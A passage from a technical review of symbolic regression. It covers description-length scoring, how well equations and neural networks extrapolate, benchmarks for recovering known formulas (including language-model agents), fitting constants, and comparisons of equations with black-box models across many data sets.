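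Suppose, for example, someone reads the drink's temperature once a minute, 36 times, with a typical error of half a degree. Stating the true law takes 12.9 nats for its form and 15.5 for its constants. Stating the look-alike, $1840/(t+20)$, takes 6.9 and 11.6, so it is about 10 nats shorter. But its poorer fit adds about 62 nats on average, so the true law gives a much shorter total description. With a typical error of 2°C, the poorer fit adds only about 4 nats, while the look-alike is still more than 8 nats shorter to state. The wrong formula then has the minimum description length, and it predicts about 13°C at 120 minutes.

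Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, derive the same kind of score from probability theory. If $m$ is a formula with $k$ free parameters and $p(m)$ is its probability before anyone sees the data, the score is approximately

$$-\ln p(m) - \ln p(D\,|\,m,\hat\theta) + \frac{k+1}{2}\ln N.$$

The last term comes from averaging the fit over all the values the parameters might have, although it looks like an invented penalty for parameters. A formula with many parameters has many settings that fit badly, and these lower its average fit.

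They compared a probabilistic search based on this score with PySR's default settings, on data sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 points at four noise levels. When the true relationship was a straight line, PySR overfitted badly at high noise. When the data were the constant 31 plus noise, PySR always returned something more complicated, while the probabilistic search always returned a constant. PySR's default rule scores each formula by its improvement over a simpler one, and a constant has no simpler formula to improve on. So a short formula from a popular program may describe a relationship that does not exist.

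Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe a noise level above which no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. Near that level, many different formulas have similar description lengths. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo suggest averaging the predictions of many plausible formulas. For extrapolation, the spread of those predictions may be as useful as the average. If one formula predicted 20°C and another 13°C, the user would at least know that the data don't determine the answer.

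All this supports in-domain prediction more directly than extrapolation. A standard result from learning theory shows why. Count a prediction as a miss if it is off by more than one degree, and suppose that the search chose from $M$ possible formulas using $N$ data points. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{miss rate on new data} \le \text{miss rate on the training data} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

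For 1,000 data points and 95% confidence, the last term is 7 percentage points if the search chose from the 2,048 possible trees of five nodes, and 13 if it chose from the 25 trillion possible trees of seventeen nodes. The guarantee holds even if the chosen formula is not the true law. But the proof assumes that the new points come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the guarantee does not cover the drink at 120 minutes.

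Description length has the same limitation, because it counts errors only on the data in hand. If two formulas agree on those data, only the preference for shorter formulas separates them. Desmond shows that description length, $L(D)$, is in effect a Bayesian probability with a prior that favours short formulas, and that one can use a different prior. A prior based on known physics formulas, for instance, can make $\sin x_1 + \sin x_2$ more plausible than $\sin(\sin(x_1 + x_2))$, although both use the same symbols. The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce. There are effectively three measured numbers for the energy field $\phi$ thought to have driven the universe's earliest expansion. The prior favouring short formulas led to $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp\phi)))$, and one based on published theories led to $\theta_0(\theta_1 + (\ln\phi)^2)$ from one set of operators.

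### Building the right form into a network

The straight-line habit of ReLU networks is harmless if the truth is a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that such networks can learn a linear relationship correctly everywhere, provided that the training data extend in all directions from the origin. A scientist can sometimes arrange for this. For the drink,

$$\ln(T - 20) = \ln 70 - 0.05t,$$

which is a straight line in $t$. Someone who knows the room's temperature could train the network to predict $\ln(T-20)$, with time counted from the middle of the measured range so that the data lie on both sides of zero. If the network learns the line, continuing it gives the right answer at 120 minutes.

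The same idea explains why some networks extrapolate well on harder problems. To find the shortest route to a town, an algorithm can add each neighbouring town's distance from the start to the length of the connecting road, then keep the smallest total. If the network's design includes the nonlinear step of taking the minimum, training only has to supply the additions, which are linear. Xu and colleagues found that graph networks, which pass information between connected points, could predict well on larger graphs and unfamiliar distances when their design or inputs included the right nonlinear steps. They tested this on shortest paths, on finding the largest number of connections at any point, and on the motion of bodies under gravity.

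Units can also help a model predict beyond its data. If the distance $d$ a ball falls depends only on gravity $g$ and time $t$, then $d/(gt^2)$ has no units and must be a constant. A network trained to predict that ratio only has to learn the number one half, so it will be right outside its training data even if its output becomes constant there.

Symmetries and conservation laws help a model generalise only in the respects they constrain. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a network that receives a point's distance from the centre but not its direction. It treats all directions alike, which is correct if the system is symmetric in that way, but it must still extrapolate to distances outside the training range. Similarly, a network that learns an energy function and computes motion from it can conserve the learned energy and still predict the wrong path.

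Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. This explains why the right form matters more than whether a person can read it. But the condition seems too strict for useful prediction. The small-swing pendulum formula is approximate, yet it works for pendulums far longer than any a student has measured. Rocha and colleagues also acknowledge that a network whose output levels off can stay close to a quantity that levels off at about the same value.

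Xu and colleagues say that choosing which structure to build into a network takes knowledge of the field or an extensive search over network designs. Symbolic regression tries many forms automatically, which helps more when nobody knows the form in advance than when a scientist already knows the relevant symmetry or limit.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict very well without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets. They simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems generated in the same way, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming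 the planet had not moved.

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces. Given the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and at two points in each of another 1,000. They tested it only at points in those 1,000 systems that resembled its training data, which should have made the task easier.

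Vafa and colleagues drew five samples of 1,000 force predictions each and used PySR, a symbolic regression tool, to search for a formula that gave the predicted force in terms of the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$. The search allowed addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, which are enough to write Newton's law. It returned a different formula for each sample, and none was right. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19m_1))$ and another was $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Three of the five did not contain the distance. As a check, they repeated the procedure with a simple model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar training examples. PySR then recovered Newton's law all five times.

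Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A safer conclusion is that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law, because the five formulas do not show that the transformer contains five laws. The check shows that PySR could find Newton's law when the predictions were good. However, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found that PySR can return a complicated formula when there is no relationship to find, and poor force predictions could similarly produce five unrelated formulas. Of the four kinds of generalisation, the transformer succeeded at in-domain prediction and failed at transfer to a new task, even after further training. The experiment did not test it on orbits outside the range of its training data.

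*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the transformer's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, and added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors.

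They then varied how many past positions the network was given, and checked whether simple weighted sums of its internal values matched physical quantities. With the last two positions, the sums matched the gravitational force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the $R^2$ for the force fell to about 0.9, but the sums matched the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. The two-position network worked more like Newton, from forces, and the 100-position network more like Kepler, from the geometry of the whole orbit.

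Within the familiar range, the network with the longer view, which fits ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represents the force. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater robustness to noise. They speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar conditions. One could test this by training both networks on a star with one planet, then adding a second planet heavy enough to pull the first off its ellipse.

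## Whether the search finds the right equation

The case for extrapolation depends on the search recovering the true law. Researchers estimate how often it does by testing whether a program can find a known formula from data generated with it. Success rates range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the formulas, the program and what counts as the same equation.

### What counts as the same equation

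Kahlmeyer and colleagues say that a program has recovered the true formula $f$ if its own formula $\hat f$ differs from $f$ only by a constant amount or a constant factor:

$$f(x) - \hat f(x) = c_0 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{f(x)}{\hat f(x)} = c_1,$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the same for every input $x$, and $c_1$ is not zero.

Under this definition, for the drink that follows $20 + 70e^{-0.05t}$, the formula $70e^{-0.05t}$ counts as a recovery although it is 20°C too low at every moment. The formula $20 + 69.9e^{-0.05t}$ is never wrong by more than 0.1°C, but it doesn't count, because the gap changes with time. Ignoring a constant offset is reasonable in a test of form, since anyone can correct it with one good measurement.

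No algorithm can decide in every case whether two expressions are equal. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore also compared the formulas at 1,000 random points, with each input between −100 and 100. This numerical check agreed with the algebra software they had been using and is far faster, so they now rely on it alone.

Search programs rank candidate equations by how well they fit the data, because the true formula isn't available for comparison. An equation can fit well and still lack a term. When $x$ is large, for example, $x^2$ is hard to distinguish from $x^2 + \log x$. Between 50 and 100, $x^2 + 4.3$ stays within 0.4 of $x^2 + \log x$, a difference that measurement errors of half a percent would hide.

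### Results on secret formulas

ERBench's main test uses 1,000 formulas that Kahlmeyer and colleagues generated and keep secret. Developers download only the data points, with the problems and variables in a new order each time, and get back only average scores. This makes it hard to tune a program to the answers. The results from June 2026, averaged over five runs, were:

| Program | Type | Recovered | Overlap with true formula |
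|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | genetic programming | 29% | 0.49 |
| gplearn | genetic programming | 5% | 0.27 |
| DSR | neural network trained anew on each problem | 0% | 0.28 |
| Linear regression | baseline | 0% | 0.25 |
| E2E | pre-trained transformer | 0% | 0.17 |
| Operon | genetic programming | 0% | 0.13 |

The last column gives partial credit. It shows the share of distinct pieces across the two expression trees that appear in both. If the true equation is $(x + y) \times z$ and the program returns $(x + y) + z$, the trees share four of six pieces ($x$, $y$, $z$ and $x + y$), so the score is 0.67.

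Kahlmeyer and colleagues read PySR's score of 0.49 as a sign that even its wrong answers contain about half of the right pieces. That seems too generous, because the average includes the 29% of formulas that PySR got right. If those scored close to 1, the rest averaged only about 0.28, the same as DSR, so PySR's wrong answers usually missed most of the right pieces.

Short equations are much easier to recover than long ones. On the Feynman equations, a public collection from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, PySR recovered nearly all those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. Many famous laws are well below that limit. The law of cooling has four operators and Planck's radiation formula has about seven. In a separate test on 40 of the Feynman equations, PySR recovered 96.5% from only five data points per input variable, and a program that searches small expressions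 systematically recovered all of them. PySR's 29% on the secret set is therefore partly due to the formulas in that set.

Every program ran with its default settings. A scientist would normally choose the operators to suit the problem and might let the search run longer, so an experienced user could probably do better than 29%. Kahlmeyer and colleagues also didn't test language-model agents. The best agent on MechBench found most of its laws, so the table probably doesn't show the limit of current systems.

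### When the inputs move

The range of the inputs can determine whether a program finds a formula, even when the data contain no noise. Kahlmeyer and colleagues took $e^x - x^3$ and slid a window ten units wide along the $x$ axis. Two search programs recovered the formula more often in some positions than in others. Between −10 and −5, $e^x$ is never more than 0.007, while $x^3$ is at least 125 in size, so adding the exponential barely reduces the error in a search guided by error.

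Another weakness of pre-trained transformers is that they learn to turn points into formulas only on ranges that their developers chose. This explains why the three that Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested did so badly on $x^2$ when the data shifted. For SymFormer, one of the three, the range is −5 to 5, where $x^2$ is a symmetrical bowl. Between 15 and 25, the same function climbs from 225 to 625 in nearly a straight line, a shape the network never learned to connect with $x^2$. It therefore has to extrapolate, which neural networks usually do badly.

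Shifting the data back doesn't fully solve the problem. With $u = x - 20$, the inputs lie between −5 and 5 again, but the function is now $u^2 + 40u + 400$, which is longer and harder to find.

### Keeping language models from reciting the answer

A language model that has read physics textbooks may give the right formula without using the data. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this on the Feynman equations, where the error fell abruptly in the first few attempts. They built 239 new problems to prevent models from relying on memorised formulas.

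The 111 problems in the first group, LSR-Transform, are known equations solved for a different variable. The kinetic energy equation, $E = \tfrac12 mv^2$, could become $v = \sqrt{2E/m}$. The other 128 (129 in a later version) form LSR-Synth, which adds invented terms to familiar ones. The equation for a chemical reaction might have an ordinary rate term plus $kA^2/(1 + \beta A^4)$, where $A$ is a concentration and $k$ and $\beta$ are constants. GPT-4o judged whether each problem was new, and two experts checked that it was plausible.

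The design of LSR-Transform mostly prevents models from solving its problems from memory, but GPT-4o-mini still recovered 7% of the equations from their descriptions alone. The best results with data in 2025 were 31.5% on LSR-Transform and 28.1% on LSR-Synth, using language models that are now very old.

These rates aren't comparable with ERBench's, because Shojaee and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the formulas after removing the constants. Its verdicts matched those of two human judges on 94.6% of a sample of 130. That standard would accept $20 + 70e^{-0.5t}$ as the law of the cooling drink, although the formula makes the drink cool ten times too fast.

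### Accurate predictions from the wrong formula

One of the invented terms in LSR-Synth, $A^2/(1 + A^4)$, shows how a wrong formula can get a good score. If the data only cover concentrations up to 0.3, plain $A^2$ stays within 1% of the true value across that range, but at a concentration of 3 it is 82 times the true value.

In practice, a search can also predict accurately without finding the right equation, at least inside the range of the data. In *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran LLM-SR, in which a language model writes formulas as short Python functions, on the 24 biology problems. Its typical error was about 0.7% of the spread in the data, but it found the right form for only four of the 24.

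Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, asked whether a language model's scientific knowledge is needed on this benchmark. They wrote a simple program with no scientific knowledge of the subject built in. It builds an equation from a fixed list of standard terms, such as powers, sines, exponentials, logarithms and products of variables. The list has up to 60 terms for a problem with three inputs. The program runs for up to five rounds, each time adding the term that lowers the error most and refitting all the constants. The researchers then ran the same procedure with terms proposed by a language model, and with both lists together.

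| Source of terms | Within 1% in-domain | Near-exact in-domain and out-of-domain | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| Language model, told what the variables mean | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, variables anonymous | 41.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Fixed list and informed language model | 77.3% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
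| Powers and products, and informed language model | 58.1% | 16.7% | 10.1% |

The first test required a formula to be accurate to within 1% at more than 95% of the test points. The second required a typical error below one ten-thousandth of the data's spread, both inside and outside the training range.

With the fixed list, the program predicted well on nearly four problems in five but found the right form for only one in five, so a good in-domain score usually did not mean it had discovered the law. The best published results for PySR and SR-Scientist, the agent that writes and revises its own analysis code, show the same problem. On these tasks, PySR predicted within 1% on 29% of problems and found the right form for 5%, while SR-Scientist predicted within 1% on 64% and found the right form for 8%.

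The gap between the second and third tests is harder to interpret. About twice as many formulas were near-exact outside the training range as had the right form. Some of the extra formulas probably had the right form but were missed, since Yao and colleagues counted a form as right only if a language model classified it as right all ten times. Others may have been approximations that stayed accurate across the whole test range. If so, a formula can extrapolate usefully without having the right form, at least over the distances tested in LSR-Synth.

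Knowing what the variables meant clearly helped the language model, but its suggestions improved on the fixed list only after Yao and colleagues had removed the exponentials, sines and logarithms. LSR-Synth's invented terms are new combinations of familiar parts, so the benchmark guards against programs reciting complete formulas, but a good score doesn't show that a program has used scientific knowledge. The benchmark also suits the simple program particularly well, because its formulas are built by combining terms and the program searches for sums of terms. Yao and colleagues don't suggest that the program is a better general method.

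Newer agents have raised the prediction scores. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessSR, which automatically improves the instructions and the order of work for a team of language-model roles that steer PySR or a formula-writing model. Its in-domain predictions were within 1% on 61% of LSR-Synth problems. That is lower than the fixed list's score, though the two groups may have treated outlying points differently.

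Scoring details matter a lot. *Coupled Harness--Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) reports 79.1% on LSR-Synth when every test point counts, and about 96% when the worst 5% of points are excluded. It also reports about 76% within 1% on LSR-Transform. These scores all measure prediction, and the experience of Yao and colleagues suggests that the rate of recovering the right equation could be much lower.

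### An agent that recovers most textbook equations

SRHarness, a system by the Tsinghua University team that made MechBench, has the highest recovery rate so far. According to 机器之心, it recovered 104 of the 111 LSR-Transform equations (93.69%), compared with 62.16% for SR-Scientist.

SRHarness is software that gives a language model ready-made tools for analysing data, fitting constants and searching for formulas. It also manages when to continue a line of search, branch off or start again. It keeps a lasting record of every candidate formula with its error and complexity, which prevents the model from losing track of a promising one in a long conversation.

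The team also ran a version of the test without the scientific background or the meanings of the variables. The results, as 机器之心 gives them, were:

| System | Equations recovered without context |
|---|---|
| SRHarness with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 72.97% (81 of 111) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 68.47% (76) |
| SR-Scientist | 39.64% (44) |
| Codex with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 20.72% (23) |

Codex is OpenAI's general coding agent. The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows, which use the same language model. The surrounding software raised the number of equations recovered from 23 to 81. A stronger model made up most of that difference without the special software. Removing all of SRHarness's tools except the one for running code cut its recovery rate from 79.28% to 67.57%, so the ready-made tools account for part of the gain.

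SRHarness found 23 fewer equations when the context was removed. The words must have helped in those cases, either because the model reasoned from them or because it remembered the equation, but the test can't distinguish these explanations. Even without names, the equations are rearranged textbook physics. A model could guess this and try familiar shapes first, but an unknown law might not have a familiar shape.

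On LSR-Synth, SRHarness with a newer DeepSeek model reached 95.52% accuracy in-domain and 92.41% out-of-domain. These figures don't measure how often it found the right form of the equation, but a drop of only about three points outside the training range is a good result for extrapolation. It also fits the evidence from Yao and colleagues that a formula can extrapolate to some extent without exactly matching the true equation.

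### Good forms with bad constants

A search can find the right form of equation and still discard it. Programs score a form by its error after fitting its constants, and the fitting can fail. The usual optimiser starts from some set of values and adjusts them to lower the error until no small change lowers it further. When constants sit inside sines or exponentials, there may be many points where this happens, and most of them fit the data poorly.

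Suppose the data follow $y = \sin(5x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 10, and a program tries the correct form, $\sin(bx)$. If the optimiser starts at $b = 3$, it stops at about 2.95 with a mean squared error of 0.94. Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of only 0.50, so the program will discard the correct form. To descend to the correct value of $b$, the optimiser has to start within about 0.45 of 5.

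Wang and colleagues measured how often this kind of failure affects LLM-SR. They refitted the formulas it had rejected in its searches on the 129 LSR-Synth problems. On average, 22% of the rejected formulas would have beaten the one LLM-SR had kept, and in the worst search 66% would have.

Their remedy, SAGE-Fit, has two main parts. It first separates the constants that are easy to fit from the rest. In $a\sin(bx + c)$, the best $a$ for any given $b$ and $c$ can be calculated exactly, as in ordinary linear regression, so the optimiser only has to search over $b$ and $c$. It then picks starting points whose predictions differ as much as possible. It compares predictions rather than constants because very different constants can give the same function, as with $\sin(x)$ and $\sin(x + 2\pi)$.

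Wang and colleagues tested this on 200 candidate formulas that had each improved a real search. They compared each optimiser's error with the lowest error reached by any of the four they tried. A standard optimiser with a single start had a much higher error than the lowest on 70% of the formulas. Giving it several starts reduced that share to 54.5%, and SAGE-Fit reduced it to 9.5%, taking about half a second per formula. The benchmark somewhat favours SAGE-Fit, because SAGE-Fit was one of the four optimisers used to set the lowest error, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

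Better fitting also helped the programs recover more equations. Given half an hour per problem, PySR solved about 4% of the LSR-Synth problems without SAGE-Fit inside the search and 12% with it, while LLM-SR went from 8% to 12%. Wang and colleagues also refitted the final formulas of the unmodified programs, so the gain must have come from keeping better forms during the search. Even with SAGE-Fit, the programs missed nearly nine problems in ten, so poor fitting is only one of the obstacles.

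Saveliev and colleagues largely avoid the problem by fitting only the weights in a sum of terms, because that fitting problem always has an exact solution. In the standard version of their method, however, the language model has to supply any constant inside a term. If it proposes $e^{-0.06t}$ for the cooling drink, no choice of weight will turn that into $e^{-0.05t}$.

### When noise makes the true formula unrecoverable

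Even a perfect search with perfect fitting misses the right equation when the noise exceeds the level that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe, because a simpler equation then has a shorter total description.

One can estimate the limit for a particular rival. Let $s^2$ be the average squared gap between the true formula and the rival at the measured points, $N$ the number of measurements, and $\sigma$ their typical error. The rival's poorer fit adds about $Ns^2/2\sigma^2$ nats to its description of the data on average. If the true formula takes $\Delta$ more nats to state, it has the shorter total when

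$$\frac{N s^2}{2\sigma^2} > \Delta.$$

For the cooling drink and its look-alike, $1840/(t + 20)$, $s^2$ is about 0.86 over the first 35 minutes, and $\Delta$ is about 9. With 36 readings, the true law scores better than the look-alike if the typical error is below about 1.3°C. Four times as many readings would double that limit to about 2.6°C.

When readings are taken can matter more than how many there are. With a typical error of 2°C, it would take about 85 readings in the first 35 minutes to rank the true law above the look-alike. A single extra reading at two hours would be enough on average, because the look-alike's prediction is 7°C too low by then. This favours agents that can request new data.

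The limit applies to what can be inferred from the data alone. Someone who knows the room's temperature can reject the look-alike equation, however noisy the readings are. Language models may use this kind of knowledge when given the names of the variables. That is a legitimate advantage in real research, but in a benchmark it is hard to tell whether a model used such knowledge or had already seen the answer.

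Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true formula to check against. When Saveliev and colleagues applied their method to genomic data, the resulting equation suggested a link between DNA methylation, a chemical marking on DNA, and the pausing of RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. They tested this by treating cells and sequencing the results, and found support for the link. That is evidence for one implication of the equation, but it doesn't establish the equation's exact form.

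## Comparisons across many data sets

Real measurements seldom come with a known formula, so tests on them can score only a model's predictions. Several groups have fitted equations and black-box models to the same collections of data sets and compared the errors. Most chose their test points at random, so they tested in-domain prediction. A few held out a whole region of the data and got quite different results.

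### Random splits

Orzechowski, La Cava and Moore (2018) began the longest-running comparison in *Where are we now?*, testing four symbolic regression programs and ten established machine-learning methods on 94 real data sets. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) expanded this into SRBench in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, comparing 14 symbolic methods with seven others, including boosted trees, a random forest and a neural network, on 252 problems. The true formula is unknown for 122 of the problems, and on many of these the equations were about as accurate as the best machine-learning models.

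That result counts against the assumption that a readable model must predict worse, but the choice of problems may have helped the equations, since a program that searches for formulas has an advantage when a formula generated the data. Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Call for Action* that half of the 122 problems were variations on one family of artificial data sets, which biased the results.

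Developers still measure new programs against the 2021 results. *DIGEST* (2026) uses the same 21 methods for comparison. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025) reports that its program, Brush, ranked second in accuracy on the problems without a known formula. The rankings help compare equation programs with each other, but the black-box models in them are five years old.

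A high benchmark rank doesn't guarantee a readable equation. Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo (2026), in *Random Symbolic Boosting*, report first place on SRBench's real-world problems. Their method generates a batch of random expression trees, fits a weighted sum of them to the model's current errors, adds that sum to the model and repeats. They prove that, with ordinary least squares, every round that captures any of the remaining error lowers the training error. But 20 rounds of 100 trees could produce an equation with 2,000 terms, which is too long to read.

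Imai Aldeia and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2025 with 25 symbolic methods and 24 data sets. They tuned most methods for up to six hours, ran each one 30 times and tested it on a quarter of the data. No method was best on every data set. Nearly all the best-performing methods used a numerical optimiser or linear regression to tune their constants, which is consistent with the evidence that searches often discard good equation forms because their constants are badly fitted.

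This edition has no boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, so it can't show how much accuracy scientists lose by using an equation instead. Its main score also overstates performance, because it takes the best of the 30 runs as judged on the test data. A scientist who ran a program 30 times would not know which run would do best on new data. If the runs had an average $R^2$ of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 30 would typically reach about 0.80.

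Half of the 24 data sets concern scientific relationships, and one of them shows how little an in-domain score can reveal. It has six rows, for the distances and orbital periods that Kepler used for his third law. Of the most accurate formulas at each size, the one closest to the law in size and accuracy was

$$1.98\tanh(0.66a - 0.56) + 0.78,$$

where $a$ is the planet's distance from the sun, and both distance and period are in standard deviations from their averages. Its $R^2$ rounds to 1.00. But the tanh function never exceeds 1, so the predicted period can't rise more than 2.76 standard deviations above the average. For the six planets known to Kepler, that is less than 40 years. Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the sun, as Kepler's actual law correctly implies.

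### Small samples

Flexible models overfit most easily when data are scarce, so equations ought to do relatively well on small samples. Wilstrup and Kasak (2021) tested this in *Symbolic regression outperforms other models for small data sets*, using 48 data sets with at least 1,000 rows each. They drew 250 rows for training and tested the models on the rest, repeating this five times per data set, which gave 240 comparisons.

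The QLattice, a symbolic regression program tested by its developers, had the highest $R^2$ in 132 comparisons. A random forest came first in 37, boosted trees in 36, linear regression in 32 and a single decision tree in 3. The QLattice's formulas were also much smaller, with at most 11 links between their parts, while 400 boosted trees at the default depth can contain about 6,000 numbers.

Both authors worked for Abzu, the company that makes the QLattice. They also chose each method's settings by counting its wins on the test data, which is a mistake, though it probably doesn't explain the result. When all 18 settings competed in each of the 240 contests, the two QLattice settings still won 142.

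The lack of tuning is a more serious problem. Wilstrup and Kasak varied only the number of trees in the forest and the boosted trees, and left all other settings at their defaults. With 250 rows, an experienced analyst would also try shallower trees or slower learning to limit overfitting. Overfitting was what hurt these models, which fitted the training data very well but lost accuracy on new rows. The data came from the same public collection as SRBench's, so artificial data sets may have helped the equations here too.

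Counting wins also ignores the size of the errors. The QLattice's average $R^2$ on new rows fell below zero for four of the 48 data sets, compared with two each for the forest and the boosted trees. These counts are too small to show that equations fail more often, but they show that a method can win most comparisons and still fail badly on some data sets.

Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data*, repeat the claim that equation learning can outperform traditional machine learning on small data sets. It can, but how often it would beat well-tuned tree-based models remains uncertain.

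### Holding out whole clusters

Muckley and colleagues tested equations both in-domain and out-of-domain on nine data sets of 158 to 4,175 rows. Six came from materials science and chemistry, and the other three covered fish weight, aerofoil noise and the age of abalone, a shellfish.

They split each data set into training, validation and test sets in 20 ways. Ten were random. For the other ten, an algorithm grouped similar rows into three to ten clusters, and each cluster went as a whole into one of the three sets, so the test rows were unlike the training rows.

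Each equation was a straight-line function of a random product like the one in the melting-temperature formula. For each split, Muckley and colleagues tried 500,000 products, kept the one with the highest squared correlation with the target in the validation set, and fitted the line to the training set. They compared the equations with a random forest and a neural network, both of which received all the original inputs, about 100 in the largest case.

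They measured error as the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the true values in the test set. A perfect model scores 0, and a score of 1 means that the typical error is as large as the spread of the data. If the score is $e$, then $R^2 = 1 - e^2$, which gives the $R^2$ values in this table:

| Test data | Median error, formula | Median error, black-box models | $R^2$, formula | $R^2$, black-box models | Contests won by the formula |
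|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 13% |
| Held-out clusters | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.41 | about 40% |

In-domain, the formula's error was twice that of the black-box models. On held-out clusters the gap almost closed, mainly because the black-box models' error more than doubled while the formula's rose by about a fifth. The formula was still slightly less accurate, so the study does not show that equations extrapolate better. It suggests, however, that a scientist who cares mostly about unfamiliar materials would often lose little accuracy by choosing an equation.

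Neither type of model did well on the held-out clusters, though the error scale makes their results look a little worse than they were. A model that predicted the training average for every row would usually have an error above 1, because a new cluster has a different average. If the training and cluster averages were one standard deviation apart, its error would be 1.41. So an error of about 0.8 means the models learned something that also applied to the new cluster.

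The formula beat the black-box models on nearly every held-out cluster for two data sets, fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules. In both, the chosen products had a squared correlation with the target above 0.85. Muckley and colleagues suggest using this correlation as a rough guide to when a formula will extrapolate well. However, they calculated it on the full data set, including the test clusters. A researcher making predictions for a new cluster couldn't do that, and a high correlation in the existing data might not hold there.

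Some features of the design favoured the formula. Muckley and colleagues chose its form using a validation cluster outside the training data, which selected for products that also predicted well in a second region. This is a sensible way to look for an equation that extrapolates, but the forest and the network did not use that cluster, either as extra training data or to choose their settings.

Both black-box models ran with default settings. Muckley and colleagues defend this by arguing that tuning often improves interpolation at the expense of extrapolation. That is plausible for tuning on random splits, but tuning on a held-out cluster might have helped. The defaults also look poorly suited to the smallest data set. At most 126 of its 158 fish were available for training, so they could all fit in a single batch. The network's limit of 200 passes then allowed only 200 small adjustments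 to its weights, so training may have stopped too early.

The 40% figure also comes from comparing the formula with one black-box model at a time. A scientist could try both black-box models on a validation cluster and keep the better one, which would be harder for the formula to beat. The ten splits of each data set also share most of their rows, so the 90 splits provide evidence closer to that of nine independent experiments.

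In another respect, the comparison was unfair to equations. Searching at random for a single product is a crude form of symbolic regression, and PySR could have returned sums, quotients and nested functions. A good equation would therefore probably have less than doubled the in-domain error. Muckley and colleagues also gave the winning product to the black-box models as an extra input. In most cases this improved their extrapolation or left it unchanged, so searching for a formula can help even someone whose priority is accuracy.

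### Beyond the range of the data

The 2022 competition in which an expert rated equations for trustworthiness also had a track for extrapolation. Gaba (2026) recounts in *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* that 13 programs were trained on inputs between −15 and 15 and tested on inputs between 15 and 40. Most had a negative $R^2$, which means they predicted less accurately than the best constant would have. The track included no black-box models, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that equations extrapolate well in general.

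Some formulas fail suddenly. For example, $1/(3.1 - x)$ never exceeds 10 for inputs from 0 to 3, but it grows without limit as $x$ approaches 3.1. A random forest can't do this because its predictions stay within the range of the outputs in its training data.

Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, hoped to use that stability to improve equations. They trained a forest, a network and PySR on six data sets, used each one to label artificial points in regions with little data, and retrained the models with those points included. This often improved PySR's equations, but the effect varied with the data set and with the model that supplied the labels. The most important gains came when PySR's most accurate equation supplied labels for a search that also took simplicity into account, so a black-box model isn't necessarily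 the best source of stability. But the extrapolation regions were the sparsest tenth of the data, and some of those points may lie well inside the overall range.

### Tuned and pre-trained rivals

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, avoided several of these faults. They compared nine readable regression methods on 137 data sets, all of them real, tuned the settings systematically, and included tests on data unlike the training data. PySR and explainable boosting machines performed best. Explainable boosting machines use boosted trees to build a separate curve for each input and then add the curves up, so a reader can plot each curve and see what its input does. They are therefore a serious competitor to equations among readable models. The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable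 model.

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison with strong black-box models. These models included TabPFN v2.5, a neural network already trained on a large number of artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known answers to predict the others, without a long training run. Cheng and colleagues turned 100 school word problems and 14 competition problems into small programs that generated noise-free tables. A program might, for example, calculate the final price of an item as $p(1-d)(1+t)$, where $p$ is the listed price, $d$ the discount and $t$ the tax rate.

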